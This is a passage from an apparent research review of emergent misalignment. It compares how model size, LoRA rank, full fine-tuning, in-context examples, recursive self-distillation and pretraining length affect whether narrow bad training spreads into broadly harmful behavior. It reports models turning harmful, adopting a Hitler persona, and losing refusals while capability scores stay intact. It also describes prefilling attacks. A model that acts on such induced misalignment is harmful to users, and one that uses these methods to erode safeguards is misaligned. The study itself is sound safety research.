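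Differences between models of similar size are also larger than most of the apparent effects of size. In EMERGE, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.220 for Gemma-3-12B. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the average gap was 1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B and about zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later model of the same size with chat training. Chat training does not consistently shrink the gap, because the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had about twice the gap of the base version.

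Release date could also matter, because developers keep changing their safety training. The two newest models in EMERGE had the smallest shifts, but the third newest, Ministral-3-14B, had the largest. Qwen3.5-397B, though from a later generation than Qwen3, also became badly misaligned in Costa and Vicente's study. Newer models may be more resistant on average, but there are too few of them to separate the effect of release date from differences between developers.

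Chance variation between training runs is another problem. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other, a difference larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. For Llama-3.1-70B, the second seed gave about twice the gap of the first. EMERGE has only one seed per model and dataset, and its confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts. Averaging over 13 datasets should reduce the noise somewhat, but the 0.039 difference between the two Qwen3 models could still change sign with another set of runs.

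## Spill-over from prompt examples and from a model's own outputs

Bad behavior can also spread without fine-tuning on bad data. A few bad answers in the prompt can make a model answer unrelated questions harmfully, and repeated training on its own initially safe answers can make it comply with harmful requests. Both settings avoid some problems with the fine-tuning comparisons. Prompt examples don't change the weights, so learning rate, step count and adapter rank can't distort a comparison of model sizes. Training on a model's own outputs does change the weights, but that experiment covers six sizes of one model family, from 0.6B to 32B parameters.

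In both settings, larger models often showed a stronger effect. This may only mean that they draw more from their prompts, not that their weights are more tightly coupled.

### Bad advice in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether this can also cause emergent misalignment. They gave each of 11 models 16 examples of bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, followed by one of 48 open-ended questions, excluding questions from the same field as the examples. In a second version, the examples were false but mostly harmless, such as the claim that knowing someone's true name lets you curse them.

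Misalignment appeared in all four model families, at rates between about 1% and 24% depending on the model and the examples. Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. After only two examples, one false statement about bulls and one about the human brain, Gemini 3 Pro told a user who needed money that they should gamble their savings at a casino.

The table gives the misalignment rates for each pair of models that Afonin and colleagues used to study size.

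| Smaller model | Larger model | Bad advice, smaller / larger | False statements, smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.5% / 9.9% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% / 21.4% | 15.9% / 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4 | 6.4% / 6.4% | 4.5% / 7.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | Qwen3 Max | 0.0% / 1.1% | 0.0% / 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Qwen3 Max | 0.0% / 1.1% | 4.5% / 1.3% |

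They counted a difference only if the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. By that rule, the larger model was more misaligned in five of nine comparisons, less misaligned in one, and tied in three. They conclude that larger models are typically more susceptible.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. Three of the five compare Qwen3 Max's rate of 1.1% or 1.3% with a rate of zero. The published intervals for the zero rates have no width, but zero misaligned answers out of about 400 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. With more realistic intervals, all three comparisons would be ties.

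That leaves Gemini 3, where Pro was clearly more misaligned than Flash with both kinds of examples. But with 64 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash after financial advice (17% against 0%) and better after sports advice (2% against 8%). Google and xAI also don't disclose their models' sizes. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, stayed below 4% with 16 examples of either kind and no further instructions, so differences between developers seem to matter more than size.

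Reasoning may explain the one comparison that went the other way. The rate on false statements was 0% for the ordinary version of Qwen3 Next 80B and 4.5% for the version that reasons before answering.

### Safety or consistency with the examples

The models often mentioned the harm in an answer before writing it. In a sample of 264 reasoning traces, 67% referred to harm, danger or recklessness. Afonin and colleagues suggest that two learned tendencies conflict, one toward safe answers and one toward continuing the pattern in the prompt. To test this, they used the false statements as prompt examples and added an instruction to prioritize either safety or the context.

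| Model | No instruction | Prioritize safety | Prioritize context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% (4.5% in the detailed results) | 0.0% | 15.1% |

Most of the results fit the hypothesis, though the context instruction had no effect on Grok 4. But almost any theory would predict more bad answers from a model told to stick to bad examples. The test also used only one model per family, so it can't show whether larger models give the context more weight.

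Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran a more informative test by keeping the harmful answers the same and changing how they presented them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the answers appeared as earlier replies to users than when they appeared as documents to consult, where it stayed below 1%. In one experiment, an instruction to continue the documents' style raised the rate from 0% to 68%, while the same instruction with safe documents produced no misalignment. Harmful text in the prompt therefore seems to cause little misalignment, at least in this model, unless the prompt presents it as behavior to continue.

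They also tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7B to 72B, with eight examples. Misalignment after financial advice was 2.7% in the smallest model and zero in the others. But many of the open models they tested refused or became incoherent, so these rates may be too close to zero to show a trend. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also showed no misalignment in a small test, so frontier models aren't necessarily susceptible.

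Harmless examples can also lead a model to adopt a harmful persona. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models innocuous facts about Hitler's life, written in the first person and without his name. After five to ten facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Qwen3 Next 80B was less susceptible and GPT-OSS 120B the least. Susceptibility therefore fell as model size increased, but three models from three developers are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

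It is unclear how far these results carry over to fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues describe the in-context effect as largely role-play, and their early experiments suggest that models adopt fine-tuned personas more fully. Still, prompt examples and fine-tuning seem to act on something in common. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same facts for two passes through the data, adding normal assistant answers to the prompt reversed 68% of the loss of alignment. After five passes, it reversed only 14%.

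### Whether larger models follow context more

Larger models tend to learn more from examples in their prompts. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that, across five families of models that process both images and text, larger models gained more from additional examples. There were exceptions, possibly because some models handle very long prompts poorly.

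But larger models can follow context less closely when it contradicts a fact they have memorized. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Larger models more often gave the memorized answer, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between parameter count and the rate of memorized answers across six kinds of fact. Some of this is because small models never learned the facts, but the correlation was still 0.48 for capitals, which nearly all models above about 1B parameters know. The wording of the question also changed the rate, by up to 95 percentage points in one model.

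These findings are compatible, because continuing a pattern is a different task from accepting a claim that contradicts what the model learned in training. Bad advice in the prompt involves both, since the model has to detect the pattern, which should be easier for a large model, and override what it learned about safety, which could be harder. It's therefore hard to predict how size should affect in-context misalignment.

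### Training on the model's own answers

In self-distillation, a model learns to behave without a piece of extra context as it would have behaved with it. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the extra context. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used a single word of praise, "Excellent", as the context in their main experiment. The version they used to compare sizes works as follows:

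1. The model answers a request x with the cue f in its prompt.
2. Training adjusts the weights so that the model, without the cue, gives similar probabilities for each token of that answer.
3. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next step.

For an answer y, the loss is

L = Σ<sub>t</sub> KL( π(· | x, f, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ‖ π(· | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) )

Here π gives the model's next-token probabilities, y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the answer before token t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradient flows only through the side without the cue.

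The training set had just 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. After training, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate test set, up from 31%. Compliance by Microsoft's Phi-4 14B rose from 26% to 94%. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

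"Misalignment" here means complying with harmful requests, which is narrower than giving harmful answers to harmless questions. In the insecure-code experiments, a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The training and test requests are also of the same type, so much of this effect is ordinary generalization between related tasks.

A second experiment comes closer to testing coupling between unrelated behaviors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained models only on harmless prompts, choosing those whose weight updates had the largest inner product with the gradient toward harmful compliance. Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 83%, while randomly chosen harmless prompts had no such effect. Training on the prompts with the lowest inner products slightly reduced compliance in Qwen3 14B, but raised it from 26% to as much as 55% in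 Phi-4. The inner product therefore helps predict side effects, but not reliably.

### The trend from 0.6B to 32B

In the Qwen3 family, compliance rose more in larger models. The 0.6B model complied slightly less after training, while the 32B model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and its score rose by 65 points on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful compliance.

This comparison is cleaner than those in most of the fine-tuning studies, but small models tended to comply more before training, so they had less room to get worse. Dividing each model's shift by its room to rise, as in EMERGE, would help. The 14B model also nearly reached the ceiling, rising 66 points to 97%. These limits probably exaggerate the trend among small models and hide any difference between 14B and 32B. They don't explain why the 0.6B model complied less after training, so the trend probably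 isn't only an artifact.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each model's results at the checkpoint where misalignment peaked on a validation set, excluding checkpoints with more than 5% broken answers. This reduces the problem of comparing models at different stages of training, but a small model might break down before its misalignment would have peaked. Learning rate could still affect the results, as in the fine-tuning studies.

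### The proposed cause

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a cue slightly shifts next-token probabilities, and that these shifts add up over repeated training. Larger models respond more strongly to prompts, so their shifts would be larger.

Small differences in the cue's effect could add up quickly over repeated rounds of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies 1% of the time and that the cue adds 0.5 to the log-odds of complying. If training absorbs the whole shift each round, compliance reaches 60% after ten rounds. With a shift of 0.2, it reaches only 7%. If the teacher never changes, the student can absorb the shift only once, so a shift of 0.5 raises compliance to just 1.6%.

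Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher, which supports the role of repetition. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found something similar when they repeatedly trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. Traits such as sycophancy mostly persisted or faded when each round started from the original model. They grew reliably only when the weights carried over between rounds and training rewarded the model's own recent answers over the original model's.

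The rest of the explanation has two problems. Before training, adding "Excellent" to the prompt left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the cue can't simply push the model a little further toward compliance each time. The changes in token probabilities were also concentrated at the start of the answer, so the cue may first disturb the usual opening of a refusal, with compliance following later, though nobody has shown this directly.

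The evidence on size is also indirect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show the token shifts only for the 14B model. For the claim that larger models shift more, they cite *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which found that self-distillation improved coding more in larger Qwen3 models. The extra context in that study included error messages and correct solutions, and making better use of these is quite different from reacting more strongly to an irrelevant word of praise.

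### Separating context from weights

A larger model could end up more misaligned because the cue changes its training targets more, or because the same change in targets spreads further through its weights. Only the second would mean that scale tightens coupling. The self-distillation results can't distinguish the two, and the prompt experiments can't measure coupling in the weights because they don't change any weights. The first explanation seems more likely to me, but the available data can't establish it, so a direct test would be valuable.

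One test would give every model size an equally strong cue. The training target could be

log target = log π(y | x) + λ [log π(y | x, f) − log π(y | x)] + constant

with λ chosen separately for each size, so that the target is always the same distance from the model's probabilities without the cue. If larger models still became more compliant, after allowing for their different starting rates, the weights would be the better explanation. If the trend disappeared, it would have come from the stronger response to context.

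A similar test could compare prompt examples with fine-tuning, following the design of *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Ghosh, Das and colleagues taught artificial languages to 18 open models, from 0.5B to 13B parameters, using the same example strings either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Larger models learned better from the prompt, but size made no difference to how well models learned from fine-tuning.

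Researchers could do the same with bad advice, using several model sizes from one family and matching the models on how often they give bad advice within the training subject. If misalignment on other subjects rose with size only for prompt examples, context-following would explain it. If it also rose after fine-tuning, that would be evidence of tighter coupling. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a similar trend, but its models differed in how much they had learned, which this matching would avoid. The examples would have to be mild enough that the models don't refuse, so false statements would be a better choice than reckless advice.

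## Adapter rank and full fine-tuning

Most comparisons of model size also don't control for how much fine-tuning can change the weights. They use the same adapter rank for every model, even though a fixed rank is a tighter limit in a wider model. This could matter a lot, since in Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuning on insecure code caused clear misalignment only at 32B, the largest of three sizes, and only with an adapter of fairly low rank.

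### How much a rank-32 adapter can change

The table compares one square weight matrix in two of these models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 3,584 | 5,120 |
| Numbers in the full matrix | 12,845,056 | 26,214,400 |
| Numbers in a rank-32 adapter | 229,376 | 327,680 |
| Adapter as a share of the matrix | 1.8% | 1.25% |

Keeping the share at 1.8% in the larger model would take a rank of about 46. The share varies more across the open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which all had rank-32 adapters. It falls from 2.5% in the 4B Qwen model to 0.9% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Domingues and colleagues also used rank 32 throughout, and list their single LoRA configuration as a limitation.

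It is unclear whether the share is the right thing to hold constant. If learning to write insecure code takes about ten independent changes to a matrix, rank 32 leaves room for them at any width, so a fixed rank is fair. If wider models spread the same skill over more directions, the rank should grow with the model.

The nominal rank also overstates how many directions an adapter uses. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports the effective rank of adapters on an 8B Qwen3 model, a measure of how many directions account for most of the update. A rank-32 adapter had an effective rank of about 10, and doubling the nominal rank to 64 raised this only to about 14. Those adapters were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the figures may differ for fine-tuning on written examples.

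### Insecure code with and without an adapter

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure-code data with either a rank-32 adapter or full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same prompt format and starting weights, but full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate. The table shows the share of all answers to the original eight questions that were misaligned.

| Starting model | Rank-32 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
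|---|---|---|
| With chat training | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Without chat training | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Compared with secure-code controls, the adapter raised the chat model's misalignment rate by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3). Full fine-tuning raised it by 0.2 points (−0.1 to 0.5). The difference held across four training seeds, so it is one of the better-replicated results on emergent misalignment in open models, though the rates are low.

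The fully fine-tuned model often answered in code, which the judge can't count as misaligned, so its overall score could understate misalignment. But when Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, no fully fine-tuned model exceeded 1.6% misalignment among its coherent prose answers. The run with the most such answers had 429, enough to rule out a rate much above 3%.

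They also measured how fine-tuning changed the activations. They defined the persona direction as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They computed the cosine between this direction and the activation drift, which is the change in average activations from before to after fine-tuning. The cosine was +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter, so the activations moved toward the persona, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so they moved away from it.

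Despite the negative cosine, full fine-tuning seems to produce no coupling along this direction, rather than reverse coupling. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the activations away from the persona, and across four seeds the cosines for insecure and secure code differed by only −0.008 ± 0.032. With a rank-32 adapter, by contrast, the cosine was +0.11 after insecure code and about zero after secure code.

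### From rank 1 to rank 64

Drake and Eberstadt then trained the 32B chat model with adapters of four ranks.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers | Insecure code | Cosine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | not stated |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | +0.05 |

Misalignment fell at every step. It fell about eightfold across all answers and fivefold among prose answers, so the shift toward answering in code explains only part of the decline. If giving an update more freedom simply let it do more damage, one might expect misalignment to rise instead.

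However, each rank had only one training run. The rank-32 adapter gave 5.1% here and 3.4% in the four-seed comparison, a difference nearly as large as the step from rank 8 to rank 32, so the overall decline is more convincing than any single step.

Another concern is that the best learning rate can depend on the rank. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning first rose and then fell as rank increased, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a steady decline after tuning the learning rate at each rank. Their result agrees in direction with the ladder above, but it also shows that tuning the learning rate can change how the effect varies with rank. Drake and Eberstadt swept the learning rate for full fine-tuning but not for the ladder.

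It is also unclear how well each model learned the intended task. The rate of insecure code was the same at ranks 1 and 32. With full fine-tuning, it was 10.8% at the end of training, compared with 9.7% for the secure-code control. The average security scores of their code differed a little more, at 32 and 37 out of 100. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a model that had barely learned to write insecure code would have few side effects at any rank.

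### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt propose that the capacity of the update determines whether training strengthens the malicious persona or learns a narrow rule for code. Strengthening the persona is an easy shortcut when a low-rank adapter leaves little room for the narrow rule, but it is unnecessary in full fine-tuning, which has plenty of room.

The earlier toy model can show how this might work. Suppose that the narrow rule now has k separate parts, each with its own strength q<sub>i</sub>, and that a low rank keeps k small. The tendency to misbehave is then

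on coding tasks: z = ap + b(q<sub>1</sub> + … + q<sub>k</sub>)

on other questions: z′ = ap

By the same reasoning as before, the share that spreads is

z′/z = a² / (a² + kb²)

With a = 2 and b = 1, the share is 80% when k = 1 and 20% when k = 16. The share falls because more of the learning goes into changes that affect only code, not because the persona has become weaker.

A real adapter is less restricted than this suggests. Drake and Eberstadt attached adapters to every linear layer, so even at rank 1, training could make hundreds of separate changes, one in each matrix. That may be enough for a narrow solution.

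There is some direct evidence for the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, pushing the 32B model's activations toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the data being harmful. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, as one would expect if the persona no longer helped.

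In a second test, researchers removed the persona direction from the activations while training a rank-32 adapter, then restored it for testing. Misalignment among prose answers was 2.0%, versus 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, versus 10.4% in the comparison run. In Nadaf's similar experiment with bad advice, the trained behavior disappeared along with the misalignment. Here most of the trained behavior remained, which is better evidence that training could produce it without the persona direction, although the result comes from a single seed.

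Full fine-tuning might also avoid misalignment just because it changes the weights more. To check, Drake and Eberstadt penalized distance from the original weights. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength. But the stronger penalties also reduced insecure code to zero, and a model that isn't learning the task gains nothing from a shortcut, so the test is weaker evidence against this explanation than it appears.

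### Why medical advice still spreads

Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice caused misalignment beyond medical advice. After this training, 22% of the 32B chat model's answers were misaligned, as were about 24% of the 7B model's. With good medical advice, the figure at 32B was about 1%.

To explain this, Drake and Eberstadt add a second variable, the distance between the training data and the persona. Insecure code is far from the persona, meaning a model can learn it without becoming generally harmful. Bad medical advice is close, so learning it changes the model's general behavior even when the update has enough capacity for a narrow solution. The account therefore predicts narrow learning only when the data are far from the persona and the update has high capacity. It also predicts that training on bad medical advice with a low-rank adapter will change general behavior. Drake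 and Eberstadt did not test this, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) had already found it.

The distance depends on more than how obviously harmful the data look. The table compares four datasets after full fine-tuning at 32B. The loss slope measures how strongly the training loss still depended on the persona direction at the end of training.

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers |
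|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The most explicit dataset caused less misalignment than the other two kinds of advice, but ranking all four datasets by loss slope gave the correct order of misalignment. A random ranking of four datasets would also be correct one time in 24. Because the slope is computed from the finished model, developers can't yet use it to predict misalignment before training.

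In the medical runs, misalignment unexpectedly rose from 24% to 50% on average across three seeds when Drake and Eberstadt steered the 7B model away from the persona throughout full fine-tuning. When they steered it along random directions instead, misalignment was 15% to 19%.

The likely reason is that training compensates for steering. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of the persona direction from the activations, and if the persona helps the model fit the data, training can change the weights to add that amount back. When the steering stops, the extra persona remains. Removing the direction completely also deletes anything that training adds along it. This difference would explain why two interventions that sound alike can have opposite effects.

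### Full fine-tuning in other models

GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that full fine-tuning on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't always prevent broad misalignment, even when the data are only insecure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports similar results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, as did two Qwen models with more than 200B parameters that were trained with only rank-32 adapters. The paper describes the GPT runs as full fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, although Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works.

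Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to the persona in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B. This is possible. Insecure code did have a weaker effect than bad advice in GPT-4o, though OpenAI's researchers attribute that to how they generated the data. But Drake and Eberstadt can't measure the distance in GPT-4o, and even in Qwen their geometric measure barely separates code from medical advice. Until someone can measure distance before training, their explanation can fit almost any result after the fact.

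The full fine-tuning runs by Turner, Soligo and colleagues are easier to reconcile with this account. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, those runs used openly harmful advice, whose effects should spread under this account, and went up to 14B parameters. Their 32B model had a low-rank adapter.

Other model families may behave differently. Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 21% of the time, roughly twice as often as its comparison model, but gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, versus 0.5% for the comparison model (p = 0.055). Learning to write insecure code doesn't guarantee misalignment, even in a model close to 32B.

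### What this means for model size

When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank sweep on Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. At rank 1, the 32B model was therefore at least five times as misaligned as either smaller model. Nadaf's 14B runs, in which insecure code caused no more misalignment than its educational control, are also consistent with a weak effect at that size.

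The adapter's shrinking share can't easily explain the jump from 14B to 32B. Both models have a width of 5,120, so an adapter of a given rank covers the same share of a square matrix in each. The 32B model gets its extra parameters from more layers and wider perceptrons. Something about the larger model itself seems to make the shortcut more useful. The loss slopes support this, since pushing the 7B model toward its persona direction barely lowered its loss on insecure code.

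This is decent evidence that coupling can tighten with parameter count when the rank is low. But it comes from one model family, with one run at each rank and size. As Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge, the sudden onset may also be partly an artifact of scoring, because counting only answers below a fixed threshold can make a gradual change look abrupt.

The trend did not appear with full fine-tuning on medical advice, which has no rank limit. The rates were about 24% at 7B and 22% at 32B, which gives no sign that the larger model is more tightly coupled. Within a single model family, then, the apparent effect of size depends on both the training data and the capacity of the update.

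In the toy model, both results could come from the same process. If a larger model has a stronger persona, so that a doubles from 2 to 4, k must rise from 16 to 64 to keep the share that spreads at 20%. The larger model would look more coupled at a fixed rank, but the difference might disappear with full fine-tuning. This could partly explain the upward trend in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where every open model used a rank-32 adapter. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-4o became misaligned without a rank limit.

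Few experiments vary both rank and model size. Rao and colleagues used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, but only at 14B, and they also changed the scaling factor and the number of adapted matrices. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, but only at 14B and on openly harmful text, according to Drake and Eberstadt. A better test would train several model sizes from one family at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, using tuned learning rates and matched task learning.

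For now, the low-rank results are probably more relevant to people who adapt large open models, because full fine-tuning is much more expensive. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight H100 data-center GPUs to fully fine-tune the 32B model, while the adapter runs fit on a single desktop-class GPU.

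## Length of pretraining and the spread of fine-tuned behavior

The comparisons of model size mostly did not account for how long each model was pretrained. Longer pretraining seems to make a model's existing skills easier to damage, though the learning-rate schedule may cause much of this. It is unclear whether longer pretraining also makes the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread further. The most direct evidence comes from a study that used insecure code to fine-tune checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining). The effect changed direction from one checkpoint to another.

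### Two ways to spend compute

The usual estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training computes the gradient. A developer can therefore spend the same compute on a small model and a lot of text, or on a larger model and less text.

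| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 6 trillion | 1.31 trillion |
| Compute (operations) | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Tokens per parameter | 857 | 41 |

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, according to DeepMind's Chinchilla study. Developers often train small models on far more tokens than this because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

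Models in the same family often train on similar amounts of text. If both models in the table had trained on 6 trillion tokens, the larger one would have used 4.6 times the compute but had only 188 tokens per parameter. A trend across such a family could therefore also come from the larger models having less text relative to their size.

### Insecure code at successive checkpoints

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows OLMo3 at 7B and 32B and Apertus at 8B and 70B through pretraining. Both families have public intermediate checkpoints, and the models were trained on 9 to 90 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

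Most of Wen and colleagues' tests use prompts. In one, the prompt contains simple sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They call such sudden switches between copying a shallow pattern and solving the task "mode-hopping".

They then fine-tuned OLMo3 checkpoints on insecure code and measured how this changed the probability of misaligned answers to broad questions. The change switched repeatedly between positive and negative across pretraining checkpoints, so the same fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

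Noise could explain some of this. Insecure code has only a weak effect on most open models of this size, and a weak effect can easily change sign. Wen and colleagues averaged over four random seeds, but they describe no secure-code control, so some of the variation may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the insecure code. They checked other explanations more thoroughly for the prompt tests. Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable, one extra training step changed almost nothing, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps without removing them.

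Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pretraining affects which ones win. To test this, they continued pretraining OLMo3-32B on text chosen to favor either pattern-copying or real arithmetic. Each choice stabilized the model's behavior in the intended direction. This supports their explanation for the arithmetic test, but they haven't tried the same experiment with emergent misalignment.

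Another of their tests is closer to the persona account. When the prompt contained 90 biographical facts about Hitler, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. A model can recognize a character reliably while its ability to connect that character to other facts fluctuates. If the connection between insecure code and a malicious character is similarly unstable, emergent misalignment could also appear and disappear between checkpoints.

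The persona direction seems more stable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and steering with the evil direction reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens. The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished chat model. Neighboring checkpoints had similar directions throughout, though with only 17 checkpoints the study could have missed brief disruptions. The results suggest that a model doesn't need trillions of tokens to acquire a usable malicious persona.

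### One checkpoint per size

Mode-hopping weakens any claim about model size that rests on one checkpoint per model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the larger of two models has an average misalignment rate 3 percentage points higher, but each model's rate varies across checkpoints with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we compare one checkpoint from each, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the larger model would look less misaligned about a third of the time. With ten independent checkpoints of each, that would fall to about 9%. Extra fine-tuning seeds or test questions wouldn't help, because they don't sample different points in pretraining.

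Both of the large comparisons of model size described earlier used finished models. Differences between pretraining checkpoints can persist through later training. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, the same general post-training with a small share of safety data. They then tested the models with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%.

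Checkpoints also differ in how well they pass on and pick up hidden preferences, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

Some apparent effects of size may be effects of compute. In the prompt tests, larger models resisted shallow patterns more often than smaller ones after training on the same number of tokens. When Wen and colleagues plotted the results against compute, the larger models had no advantage. They didn't make this comparison for emergent misalignment.

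### Damage from longer pretraining

Other studies have measured how pretraining length affects the damage that fine-tuning does to existing skills. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The original model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned version got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one at following instructions and about 2% worse on reasoning questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, which refers to the length of pretraining rather than the excessive fine-tuning discussed in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

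OLMo-7B did not get worse after fine-tuning at any point up to 3 trillion pretraining tokens. This could mean that larger models are more robust, or that this one had not trained long enough to get worse. If the effect depends on tokens per parameter, the 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which the 1B model began to get worse.

Quantization, which slightly disturbs a model's weights by rounding them to save memory, provides some evidence for this. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The damage from rounding grew roughly as a power of D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. If the same law held for much larger models, the 7B model in the equal-compute pair would be more fragile than the 32B one. Using extra compute to train on more tokens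 would make a model more fragile, while using it to add parameters would make the model less fragile.

Comparing public checkpoints from one run confounds the length of pretraining with the learning rate, which usually falls as pretraining proceeds. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics and code. For a given amount of noise or a given fine-tuning learning rate, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text.

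### Why longer pretraining could add fragility

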